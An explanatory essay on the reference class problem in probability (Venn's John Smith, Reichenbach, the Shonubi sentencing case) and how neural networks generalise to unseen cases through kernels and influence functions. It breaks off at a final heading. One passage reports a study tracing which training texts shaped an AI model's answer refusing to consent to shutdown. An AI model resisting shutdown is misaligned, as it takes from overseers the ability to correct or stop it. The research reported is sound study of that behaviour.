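# How neural networks make predictions for unique individuals, and why they generalise at all

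## What is a reference class, and why is it empty for a unique individual?

A reference class is a group of past cases whose observed frequency serves as the probability for a new case. If an insurer's records show that eight in ten men aged fifty lived another eleven years, the insurer may give the next fifty-year-old applicant an 80 per cent chance of reaching sixty-one. Doctors estimate the risk of a stroke in much the same way, and lenders the risk of a default. Neural networks now produce a growing share of these estimates. They are computer models with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on past cases until the outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. New patients and borrowers are never exact copies of the ones in those records, yet a network's predictions for them are often useful. Mathematics explains part of this success and experiments explain another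 part, but the problem of how to assign a probability to a unique individual is philosophical and much older than computers.

### From a group's frequency to one person's chance

A frequency describes a group, and applying it to one member takes a further step. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, considers a population in which 3 per cent of people have a heart attack within ten years. Everyone in it might have a 3 per cent risk, or three people in every hundred might have been certain to have a heart attack and the other 97 certain not to. Both possibilities give the same count, and a doctor has only the group's rate. Philosophers and statisticians call the supposed number for one particular person an individual probability, and they disagree about whether it exists.

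The reference class problem is that a person belongs to many classes, which can give different probabilities for the same event. Devanesan traces the discussion back to 1866 and the English logician John Venn, whose standard example was an imaginary John Smith. Suppose that 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. John Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. All three frequencies are correct, but each gives him a different chance of surviving the year. He has an indefinite number of attributes, so he belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and examining him doesn't show which class is the proper one.

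When one class lies inside another, Venn advised using the narrower one, as long as it holds enough cases to give a stable figure. The choice is harder when classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined statistics on which a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and benefits nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). Smith, who is both English and consumptive, wants to know whether to go.

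The two figures are compatible, but they don't determine the success rate for consumptive English visitors. Suppose 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have gone to Madeira, with 50 people in both groups, and that 100 of the English did well and 100 of the consumptives did badly. Those 50 could all be among the English who did well or all among the consumptives who did badly, so their success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent without changing either figure.

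Venn concluded that each figure is an average over a group and doesn't describe Smith himself. An insurance office could charge him at either rate and balance its books in the long run, at least until consumptive English people noticed which label earned the lower premium and started using it, which would change the mix of people behind both averages. The averages are good enough for the office, but they are little help to Smith, who is a single case and has to decide whether to take the boat.

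### The narrowest class with enough cases in it

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach named the reference class problem and in 1949 proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, Buchholz (2023) links narrowness to the number of attributes that define a class, and counts information as reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions.

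These two demands conflict. Suppose 60 per cent of people in a class recover, and the class consists of two equal halves that differ in some attribute. If the halves recover at 90 and 30 per cent, using the pooled figure for everyone gives a squared error of 0.09 (0.3 squared). If they recover at 61 and 59 per cent, the error is only 0.0001. Splitting the class removes this error, but each half then has half as many records, and the expected squared error of a frequency from n records is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate. For the 90/30 split, a few records are enough to make the narrower classes better. For the 61/59 split, the extra sampling error outweighs the gain until the undivided class holds about 2,400 records. No fixed number of cases therefore makes a class reliable enough, because the number needed depends on how much the attribute matters, which must itself be estimated from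 the records.

Preferring narrow classes also causes problems. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, pointed out that classes cannot all be ranked from widest to narrowest. For example, men over 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower classes than men, but neither is narrower than the other. Reichenbach had no formula for classes that partly overlap, and recommended collecting statistics on the overlap. If we keep choosing narrower classes, we eventually reach one that contains only the person in question, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

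In 1971, Wesley Salmon added a third criterion, homogeneity, to determine where the narrowing should stop. Within a class A, an attribute C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if learning C changes the probability of B, that is, if P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | A). Salmon proposed dividing the class by every attribute known to be relevant and by no irrelevant ones. A forty-year-old man who wants to know his chance of living another fifteen years should therefore look at people who share his smoking habits, whatever their initials.

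This definition is hard to fault, but applying it requires the statistics that are missing. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant and independent attributes, with the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate for each test, has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks relevant by luck. Some attributes also matter only in combination, and discovering that requires records of the combination.

### The Shonubi case

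Charles Shonubi's prison term depended on a choice of this kind. Newman (1997) set out the facts for the federal appeals court in *United States v. Shonubi*. Customs officers stopped Shonubi at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on 10 December 1991, after a flight from Nigeria, and found that he had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. The trial judge found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and under the sentencing guidelines his punishment depended on the total quantity from all eight. *Assessing the Statistical Evidence in the Shonubi Case* notes that the only evidence of actual narcotics came from the last trip.

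The trial judge first multiplied the 427.4 grams from Shonubi's last trip by eight. In Reichenbach's terms, he used a reference class with one member, that last trip. The appeals court sent the case back, and the experts then turned to records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport over the same period. Their average load was 432.1 grams. The government's expert had a computer draw seven of the 117 loads at random, add them up and repeat this 100,000 times. From the results, he estimated a 75 per cent probability that Shonubi's seven earlier trips came to more than 2,712.6 grams. A court-appointed panel assumed that swallowers start small and improve with practice, so it assigned the smallest of the 117 loads to Shonubi's first trip and increased the quantity to 427.4 grams by his last. The judge built his own model, using cautious quantities and discounting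 them by the chance that Shonubi had carried no heroin on a given trip.

| Basis for the seven earlier trips | Total for all eight trips |
|---|---|
| The load on the last trip | 3,419 g |
| The average load of the 117 others | 3,452 g |
| Practice, with equal increases | 1,930 g |
| Practice, with slower improvement | 1,479 g |
| The trial judge's own model | 2,110 g |

The guidelines drew lines at one and three kilograms, so these differences meant years in prison. The rows also don't cover every possible class. *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class* (Colyvan, Regan and Ferson, 2001) brought the case to philosophers, and Buchholz lists further classes from the literature: all smugglers at the airport, all Nigerian smugglers at any airport, and toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, where Shonubi worked as one. Using the class of toll collectors would presumably put the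 estimated total close to zero.

The trial judge settled on one to three kilograms and imposed 151 months, the same sentence as before. Newman threw it out again because the law of that circuit required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi himself had done, and the loads carried by 117 other people did not qualify. In his last opinion in the case, *United States v. Shonubi* (Weinstein, 1997), the trial judge reduced the term to 97 months and protested that the federal rules admit any relevant evidence and have no category called "specific".

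Weinstein had a point, because the 427.4 grams was an extrapolation too. A chemist had weighed the heroin in four balloons and multiplied the average by 103. This estimate differs from the others in how the cases entered the class. The chemist picked the four balloons at random from the 103, so only chance could make them unrepresentative. The 117 couriers are the ones customs caught, and if heavier loads make capture more likely, their average is too high for the seven trips on which Shonubi got through customs. A statistician for the defence drew this distinction between a random sample and an observational study, and it is a better reason to distrust the couriers' average than the fact that they are other people.

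### The problem outside frequentism

Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects not only the frequency interpretation of probability but the other common ones too. One of these treats probability as a propensity, meaning a set-up's physical tendency to produce an outcome. That helps with a die, since every toss repeats the same set-up. But with a patient, somebody has to decide which facts about her belong to the set-up, and that means choosing a reference class again.

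Another view treats probability as credence, a person's degree of belief. Devanesan, replying to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, who had recommended credences for medicine, uses a dilemma from Hájek. If credences only have to obey the axioms of probability, someone may have a credence of 0.99 that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as their credence that it won't is 0.01. Credences that unconstrained can't guide treatment. If evidence must constrain them, that evidence consists largely of frequencies in classes, and the patient belongs to several, so reinterpreting the probability as a belief doesn't settle which frequency it should be based on.

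### Counting the cells

Using only the people who match the newcomer on everything could avoid the problem of choosing a reference class, but exact matches become rare as the number of attributes grows. If each person is described by yes/no attributes, every combination of answers defines a cell, and each added attribute doubles the number of cells. The table shows the average number of exact matches for a newcomer among 10,000 records spread evenly over the cells.

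| Yes/no attributes | Cells | Average exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 312.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0095 |
| 33 | 8,589,934,592 | 0.0000012 |

With 20 yes-or-no attributes, about 99 newcomers in 100 match nobody in the records. Estimating a rate near one half to within three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 records, so doing this for every combination of the 20 attributes would take about a billion. With 33 attributes, there are more combinations than living people.

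Attributes in real records tend to go together, so people cluster in common combinations. They therefore have more matches on average than if records were spread evenly, and someone with an ordinary profile may have many. But a hospital file can hold hundreds of entries, many of them measurements with far more than two possible values, and at that level of detail clustering adds few matches.

For a Bayesian, someone who starts from a prior probability distribution and revises it as data arrive, "empty" has an exact meaning. Suppose the unknown recovery rate in a cell has a prior from the standard beta family, with two positive numbers a and b that work like imaginary earlier recoveries and failures. After n real records from the cell, s of them recoveries, the estimate is

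(a + s) / (a + b + n).

In an empty cell, s and n are both zero, so the estimate is a/(a + b), the same as before any data came in. The whole posterior distribution equals the prior. Even with 10,000 records in other cells, a doctor who began with a = b = 1 still estimates 50 per cent, and one who began with a = 3 and b = 97 still estimates 3 per cent.

Records from other cells have changed neither, because this calculation treats the cells as unrelated. A prior can also relate the cells, so that recoveries in other cells raise the estimate for the empty one. Which records count, and how much, then depends entirely on how the prior relates the cells, and the empty cell has no records to check that assumption against.

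Devanesan gives a medical case with this structure, in which doctors know the effect of each of two drugs but have no data on patients who take both. Suppose 40 per cent of patients recover untreated and 60 per cent recover on either drug alone. If the benefits add, 80 per cent will recover on both. If the two drugs do the same job, 60 per cent will, and if they cancel out, 40 per cent will. All three possibilities fit the records. Devanesan concludes that without evidence about the interaction, there is no credence a doctor can rationally adopt. That seems too strong, since a doctor treating such a patient can adopt one and may have to, but it will come from her assumption about how the drugs combine.

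### The same problem in the terms of machine learning

In machine learning, the attributes are called features, and a training example is the features and outcome of one past case. A model is a formula that turns features into a prediction, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula. In a neural network, the formula is made up of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, using parameters as the weights, and then applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero.

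A loss function scores each prediction against what happened. A common one is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A 90 per cent forecast gives a loss of 0.105 if the event occurs and 2.303 if it does not. Training lowers the average loss over the examples, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Take a model with a single parameter w that predicts w times x, and one example with x = 2 and outcome 6. At w = 1, the prediction is 2, the squared loss is 16 and the slope of the loss is −16, so raising w reduces the loss. Raising w by 0.05 times the size of the slope, or 0.8, brings it to 1.8 and the loss down to 5.76. A network does this for all its parameters at once. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a few examples.

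Training error is the error on the examples used for training, and test error is the error on fresh examples from the same source. A model generalises if it does well on cases that were not in the training data. It overfits if it captures accidents of the training data in a way that makes its predictions on new cases worse. Buchholz connects this with Reichenbach's two demands: a narrow class means many features and few records, and a classical model in that position can memorise the records and predict badly. (He also argues that deep networks escape the reference class problem in some settings.)

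The table of cells is a model with 1,048,576 parameters, one for each cell. As long as no two people in the same cell had different outcomes, gradient descent can reduce the training error on the 10,000 records to zero. For a newcomer in an empty cell, the model predicts whatever value the cell had before training, because no example changed it. That value is like the Bayesian's untouched prior. A formula with one weight per feature and a constant has only 21 parameters. Each weight affects the predictions for half of the cells, so fitting the formula to the records gives a prediction for every cell, including the empty ones. But this relies on a rigid assumption. If two drugs each help on their own, the formula cannot represent the possibility that they cancel out when taken together.

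A large network can be overparameterised, meaning that it has far more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Such a network could in principle reproduce the table, approximate a simple formula, or learn any of many other solutions that all have zero training error but give different predictions in the cells with no records. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of these solutions to another. In an empty cell, the prediction depends on that bias as completely as the Bayesian's estimate depends on the prior.

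## How does a network reach a prediction for a case it has never seen?

Fitting a neural network to one past case also shifts its predictions for other cases, because all its predictions use the same parameters. An example with only two features shows that the size and direction of each shift depend on the form of the network's formula.

### One empty cell, several answers

Suppose an outcome occurs in 10 per cent of people with neither feature A nor feature B, 30 per cent of people with only A, and 25 per cent of people with only B. Nobody in the records has both features, and a model has to predict the outcome for the first person who does.

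It could add probabilities. A goes with 20 extra percentage points and B with 15, so the prediction for a case with both is 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 per cent. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, adds log-odds instead. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding log-odds means multiplying odds. The odds are 1/9 with neither feature, 3/7 with A only and 1/3 with B only, so A multiplies the odds by 27/7 and B by 3. With both, the odds are 1/9 × 27/7 × 3 = 9/7, a probability of about 56 per cent.

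Each of these models has three parameters and reproduces the three observed rates exactly, so they have the same training error. Other rules fit the records equally well.

| How the two features combine | Prediction for someone with both |
|---|---|
| Each is an independent extra cause (multiply the chances of escaping the outcome) | 42% |
| Add probabilities | 45% |
| Add log-odds | 56% |
| Multiply probabilities | 75% |

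More records from the three filled cells would make the observed rates more precise, but wouldn't favour any row of the table. The choice between 42 and 75 per cent comes from the inductive bias. A network with no layers between input and output, and the usual last step that turns log-odds into a probability, is logistic regression and predicts 56 per cent. With extra layers, the prediction could be almost anything, depending on the network's architecture, starting parameters and training procedure.

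Even with the formula fixed, the prediction depends heavily on the records in the filled cells. If new records raised the rate for people with only A to 40 per cent, the log-odds model's prediction for people with both features would rise from 56 to 67 per cent. If the rate for people with neither feature rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the prediction would fall from 56 to 45 per cent, because A and B would appear to make less difference.

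### Partial pooling and Gaussian processes

Statisticians also share information between groups, for example with a hierarchical Bayesian model. It treats the rates in different cells as draws from one common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the records. The estimate for a cell with s outcomes in n records can still be (a + s)/(a + b + n), but a and b are now estimated from the other cells' records.

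Suppose we estimate a = 4 and b = 16 from the other cells, which gives an average rate of 20 per cent. A cell with 3 outcomes in 5 records then gets an estimate of 28 per cent, while one with 300 in 500 gets 58 per cent. An empty cell gets 20 per cent. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because each estimate lies between the cell's own rate and the average of the pool.

That average does not depend on the newcomer's features, but a modeller can centre the prior on a formula's prediction instead. For people with both A and B, the modeller could give the log-odds model's 56 per cent the same weight as 20 imaginary records. If only two of the first ten real people with both features had the outcome, the estimate would drop to 44 per cent. With no real records for the combination, the estimate is the formula's prediction, and each new record reduces that prediction's weight.

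Gaussian-process regression replaces the cells with degrees of similarity. The modeller chooses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity between any two cases. Suppose a new patient has a similarity of 0.8 to one training patient and 0.5 to a second, and those two have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. If the outcomes contain no noise, the method starts from the prior average and adds 0.73 times the first patient's deviation from it and 0.13 times the second's. The second patient gets a small weight because she resembles the first, whose outcome already supplies most of the same information. A new patient with no similarity to anyone in the training data gets the prior average.

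The table of cells is the special case in which two people have a similarity of 1 if they share a cell and 0 if they don't. Networks are more directly connected to the method. Simon, Kunin and colleagues note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that infinitely wide networks, treated as Bayesian models, have the statistics of Gaussian processes. In an ordinary network, gradient descent produces a kernel without anyone choosing one by hand.

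### How one training example moves another prediction

Write f(x) for the network's output for case x. Its gradient, ∇f(x), is a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast f(x) changes as that parameter changes. One step of gradient descent on training example i alters the parameters by

Δw = −η · L′ᵢ · ∇f(xᵢ),

where η is the step size and L′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the network's output for it. For a small step, the output for a new case x changes by the inner product of its own gradient with Δw (multiply matching entries and add the results):

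Δf(x) ≈ −η · L′ᵢ · [∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)].

The quantity in square brackets is the tangent kernel, K(x, xᵢ). An example therefore has a large effect on a new prediction if the network's error on that example was large and the two outputs depend on the same parameters in the same way. The example has no effect on the new prediction when the gradients of the two outputs are orthogonal, and it moves the new prediction in the opposite direction to its own output when the gradients point in opposing directions.

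We can check this with the one-parameter model from the previous section, which predicts w times x. A step of size 0.05 on an example with x = 2 and outcome 6 raised w from 1 to 1.8, so the prediction for a new case with x = 5 rose from 5 to 9. The gradient of the prediction with respect to w is x, so the kernel for these two cases is 2 × 5 = 10. The derivative of the squared loss is L′ = 2 × (2 − 6) = −8, and 0.05 × 8 × 10 gives the same increase of 4.

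For the model that adds log-odds, f is the log-odds. Its gradient has three entries, a 1 for the constant and a 1 or 0 for each of A and B, depending on whether the feature is present. The table gives the kernel between training examples and a new case with both features.

| Training example has | Kernel in the table of cells | Kernel in the log-odds model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 1 |
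| A only | 0 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 3 |

These numbers describe single steps, and later steps partly undo earlier ones. If someone with neither feature has the outcome, a step on that record raises the constant, and so raises everyone's log-odds. The predictions for people with A only or B only are then too high, and steps on their records reduce the weights of A and B. By the end of training, the newcomer's log-odds equal the log-odds for people with A only, plus those for people with B only, minus those for people with neither. Because of that subtraction, a higher rate among people with neither feature lowered the prediction from 56 to 45 per cent. An ordinary reference class averages its members, so no such class drawn from these records could give a figure above 30 per cent.

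### From one step to a whole training run

The sum over many steps is simple if the gradients stay the same throughout. Simon and colleagues describe this case by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the starting parameters. The kernel at those parameters is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. With squared error and small steps, the trained model's predictions are those of kernel ridge regression, which uses the same weighted sums as Gaussian-process regression. Very wide networks come close to this if their starting weights have a suitable scale: each parameter barely moves, but the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. (The fixed kernel also determines which patterns such a network learns first.)

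Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, let the gradients change and added up the contributions along the whole path. For infinitely small steps, the result is

final f(x) = starting f(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) · Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where t is training time and Kₜ is the tangent kernel at that moment. Every trained prediction is thus the untrained network's prediction plus one contribution from each training example. This amounts to a soft reference class, in which all past cases are members but their weights differ from one newcomer to the next and may be negative.

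The title of that paper somewhat overstates its theorem. A kernel machine keeps its training examples and compares each new case with them, using example weights that are the same for every case. In Domingos's formula the weights depend on x, as he acknowledges. The derivation also assumes tiny training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes that assumption by following the new case's gradient between one set of parameters and the next, which gives an exact sum with one kernel machine for each training step. Both versions require the full history of the training run to compute the weights, so they can explain a prediction afterwards but are of little use for predicting it beforehand.

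### How training changes who counts as similar

A simpler way to find similar cases is to look for the newcomer's nearest neighbours, the records that match the newcomer on the most features. With 20 unrelated yes/no features and 10,000 records, the nearest neighbour typically differs from the newcomer on about two features. With 1,000 such features, two people picked at random differ on about 500, and the nearest of the 10,000 still differs from the newcomer on about 440.

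Now suppose that only three of the 1,000 features affect the outcome. The nearest neighbour matches the newcomer on all three about 18 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 12.5 per cent for a random record. Yet about 1,250 of the 10,000 records match on all three. A method that used only those three features would have plenty of relevant cases, but it would first have to find out which three matter.

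Networks can do this because their kernel changes during training. Simon and colleagues distinguish a "lazy" regime, where the kernel stays nearly fixed, from a "rich" one, where the network learns features. To illustrate, they train a network with 200 hidden units (the weighted sums in its middle layer) to imitate one with three. When they multiply the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly move even though the loss falls. When the multiplier is 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions that the three-unit network uses.

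The effect on similarity is easiest to see in the first layer. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in 2024 that training changes how far apart the first layer's weights place two inputs. The squared distance between them becomes roughly proportional to the square of the output's sensitivity to their difference, averaged over the data. Two patients who differ only in a feature that never affects the output therefore come out of the first layer nearly identical, even if their raw records differ widely in that feature. The rule is approximate, and theorists have only partly explained it. But Simon and colleagues also cite proofs that, when an outcome depends on a few directions in the data, networks that learn features need fewer examples than methods with a fixed kernel.

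Domingos thought his formula cast doubt on the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data, since they compare cases through the gradients of a function whose form the designer chose in advance. But the gradients in his integral come from every stage of training, and they change if the network learns features. The formula holds whether or not a network learns features, so it can't show whether a real network does.

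Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, tracked the kernel, which measures how similar the network treats two cases as being, through a training run. The change from the starting kernel peaked at 4.8 times that kernel's own size and settled at 2.4 times, so similarities calculated from the untrained network would have been badly wrong. They also proved that under squared error, with continuous training, the movement of the predictions on the training cases completely determines the movement on new cases, however much the kernel changes. In their experiment, the calculated and actual movements had a correlation of 0.991, with a relative error of 0.165. But the calculation uses gradients from the same run, so it can't be used to tell in advance which cases the network will come to treat as alike.

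Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a narrower task, may be closer to the lazy regime. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear in the parameters. If that is right, when a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its own patients, the earlier training mostly determines which patients the model treats as similar, and the hospital's patients mainly supply the outcomes.

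### Which documents sway a language model's answer

Language models are networks that predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers first train them on a huge collection of documents, which is called pretraining, and users then ask them many questions that occur nowhere in that collection. Adding up every document's contribution along the whole run would be far too expensive. Researchers therefore mostly use influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how an output would change if someone removed one training example and retrained the model. In its usual form, the effect of giving example i slightly more weight is

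−∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ,

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Without H⁻¹, this is the effect of a single gradient step. The extra factor allows for the other examples, which pull the parameters back. In the example with A and B, it is what turns the weight of people with neither feature from positive to negative.

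A model with billions of parameters has a Hessian too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) does this for models of up to 52 billion parameters. One test case was an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top two passages shared the answer's theme but few of its words. The first was a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

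Influence was also spread over many passages, so a few memorised ones could not account for typical answers. However, even a similar passage had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the question came before those related to the answer. Reversing their order brought the influence close to zero.

Arithmetic with new numbers is a good test of how a model handles a case it has never seen. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. For the mathematical questions, such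 as (7 − 4) × 7, they found the answer there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

The documents that most influenced answers to mathematical questions mostly showed how to solve that type of problem. For all 20 questions about finding the slope of a line through two points, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included ones that gave the method in code or formulas. Documents that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence answers to problems of the same type with different numbers, whereas most factual questions had separate sets of influential documents. Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents in this way, so similar wording is unlikely to explain the overlap.

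Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the pretraining data, and they acknowledge that the models might be relying on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained many of the intermediate answers, such as 7 − 4 = 3, and these ranked low. This argument is reasonable for simple arithmetic, where worked answers are common, but it would be weaker for harder problems, whose solutions might appear only once or twice in all the pretraining data.

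### Checking influence by retraining

All these rankings rely on an approximation that may be poor. The formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large networks before they reach a minimum, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues knew that influence functions often fail to match the results of retraining, and treated the functions as estimates of a more local change around the finished parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data in language models. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that using a single type of method may give an incomplete view.

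Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, say that identifying the most influential training data is a fundamental open problem. Their method starts from a generated text, trains the model slightly towards and away from it, and measures how the loss on each training example changes. For a single small step, this is the same inner product of gradients as before, because the tangent kernel between two cases is the same in either order.

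In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples are related to the behaviour in question. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then applied influence functions to the test items that a model got right only when it had seen those sentences. For the model trained on the most text, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern when it was a quantifier after "there", as in "There are few cars". When the pattern was a reflexive pronoun, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent contained it, whereas a keyword search scored 100 per cent.

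Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" to "his". For facts in the model trained on Wikipedia, such as Paris being the capital of France, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two places and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some of these ranked highly only because the scoring method favoured very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." But for facts with enough support in the data, removing the supporting sentences only reduced accuracy from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent, so the models got many of their correct answers without them. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and influence estimates can change from one training run to the next.

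Instead of estimating influence, researchers can also remove examples of a particular kind from the training data and test whether a model still handles new ones. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) did this with the unusual English construction in "a beautiful five days". It compared models trained on about 100 million words of text with and without the 2,448 detected examples of the construction. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days", which would happen 6.25 per cent of the time by chance. Models that had seen the construction passed 70 per cent of the items, and models trained without the detected examples passed 47 per cent. Models that only count two-word or four-word sequences, and so rely on frequencies in a literal reference class, passed none, even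 when trained on the full text.

To find out what the models had learned from instead, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions from the training text. Without phrases like "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural as a single amount, the models gave unseen examples of the construction a probability 36.5 per cent lower on average. Removing the same quantity of other text made little difference. A few missed examples did not seem to explain the result either, since it held when the researchers simulated a detector that had overlooked 300 of them. Among models trained on the construction, those given a wider variety of adjectives, numbers and nouns in it did better on new examples than those given the same few combinations repeatedly.

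## Do neural networks solve the reference class problem?

A trained network gives each past case some weight in its prediction for a new person, so nobody has to choose a reference class by hand. Buchholz argued in 2023 that deep networks (those with many layers) can overcome the reference class problem in some settings. Roth and Tolbert replied in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (2025) that training a model groups past cases automatically but doesn't avoid the problem.

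Buchholz asks which past cases lead to accurate predictions. By that standard, a method succeeds if it predicts new cases well, even if nobody can name the reference class it used. He doesn't claim that networks discover a person's true individual probability.

### Choosing a class by choosing a model

Two commentators on the Shonubi case, Cheng in 2009 and Franklin in 2010, had already proposed leaving the choice to statistics. They treated the attributes that define a class as variables in a statistical model, so choosing a class meant choosing which variables to include. Cheng recommended the model with the lowest score on the Akaike information criterion,

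AIC = 2p − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of parameters and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded outcomes. An extra parameter improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

In the first section's example, 60 per cent of a class recover, with a rate of 61 per cent in one half and 59 in the other. Giving each half its own rate adds one parameter. With n records, this raises ln L by about 0.5 + n/4,800 on average, which passes 1 at about 2,400 records, the same point at which the narrower classes start to predict better. We can therefore use the criterion to make Reichenbach's trade-off between narrowness and reliability without knowing the true rates, though chance can change the decision in any one set of records. An irrelevant variable passes the test about 16 per cent of the time, so testing 1,000 of them separately will let in about 160.

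Franklin recommended starting with every available variable and applying a feature-selection method, which shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables or removes them.

Buchholz accepts that these methods may work for cases like Shonubi's, where the proposed classes use only a few attributes. He doubts that they work when thousands of features each carry a little information. A photograph, for example, can have more pixels than the training set has photographs. A classical model that keeps all the pixels will overfit, while one that keeps only a few will lose relevant information, and the class it defines will be neither narrow nor homogeneous.

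### Buchholz's argument

Buchholz matches features of modern data and networks to the three traditional criteria for a good reference class: narrowness, reliable information and homogeneity. Each added feature describes the new individual more precisely, so data with many features give a narrow class. Large numbers of records make the information reliable. For homogeneity, he relies on the finding that large networks often predict new cases well even after fitting every training example exactly, although a classical statistician would take such a fit as a sign of overfitting.

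He calls a class predictively homogeneous if it is defined by all the features that matter for the prediction and no others. Training should find all the relevant features, he argues, because adding a missing one would reduce the training error further. Stochastic gradient descent also tends to find solutions with small weights, so irrelevant features should end up with weights at or near zero. The resulting class would be both very narrow and homogeneous. His main example is image classification, where networks learn which pixels to use without anyone selecting them.

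Buchholz limits this conclusion to settings with many features and many records. Outside such settings, he thinks networks may do no better than classical statistics. Training can also stop at a local minimum, where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the error but a better solution exists elsewhere, and relevant features may then be missing. The network also has to work reliably, and he notes that tiny changes to an image can cause some networks to misclassify it. His account of reliability assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data.

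Even within them, the first two steps don't quite combine as Buchholz needs. Reichenbach wanted a narrow class that contained enough cases, whereas Buchholz counts the records in the whole dataset. A hospital with a million patients and 1,000 features recorded for each may still have no exact match for a new patient. The reliability of the prediction then depends on how the network generalises from patients who don't match.

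### Does training discard irrelevant features?

Training error can't show that a network uses all the relevant features and only those. Once the error reaches zero, adding another feature can't lower it, whether or not that feature is relevant. When there are more features than records, even a linear formula can usually fit the outcomes exactly, including outcomes chosen by coin toss.

Small weights don't guarantee that irrelevant features drop out either. Suppose a heart condition adds two days to a hospital stay, and every patient in the records who has the condition also wears a red wristband. A linear model fits these records if its weights for the condition and the wristband add up to 2. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at 1 and 1. The squares of these weights add up to 2, while the squares of the correct weights, 2 and 0, add up to 4. The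 preference for small weights gives half the effect to a wristband that does nothing. For a patient with the condition but no wristband, the model predicts one extra day instead of two. New cases from the same hospital won't reveal the mistake as long as wristbands and heart conditions still go together.

The research on feature learning in the previous section gives Buchholz's argument some support, since training can make a network less sensitive to features that don't affect the outcome. But this has to be checked for each network, and a perfect fit to the training data isn't evidence that it has happened.

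Low test error is better evidence, but it is an average over many people. Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and half the people in each have the outcome. One model predicts 50 per cent for the first group and 70 per cent for the second, and another model does the reverse. Both have an expected squared error of 0.27, but their predictions for each person differ by 20 percentage points. A member of the first group can't use the test errors to choose between 50 and 70 per cent.

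Buchholz could fairly answer that he only set out to explain accurate prediction, and networks do often predict accurately from data on which the methods of Cheng and Franklin would fail. But John Smith wanted to know his own chances, and a model's average accuracy doesn't show that its estimate for him is good.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

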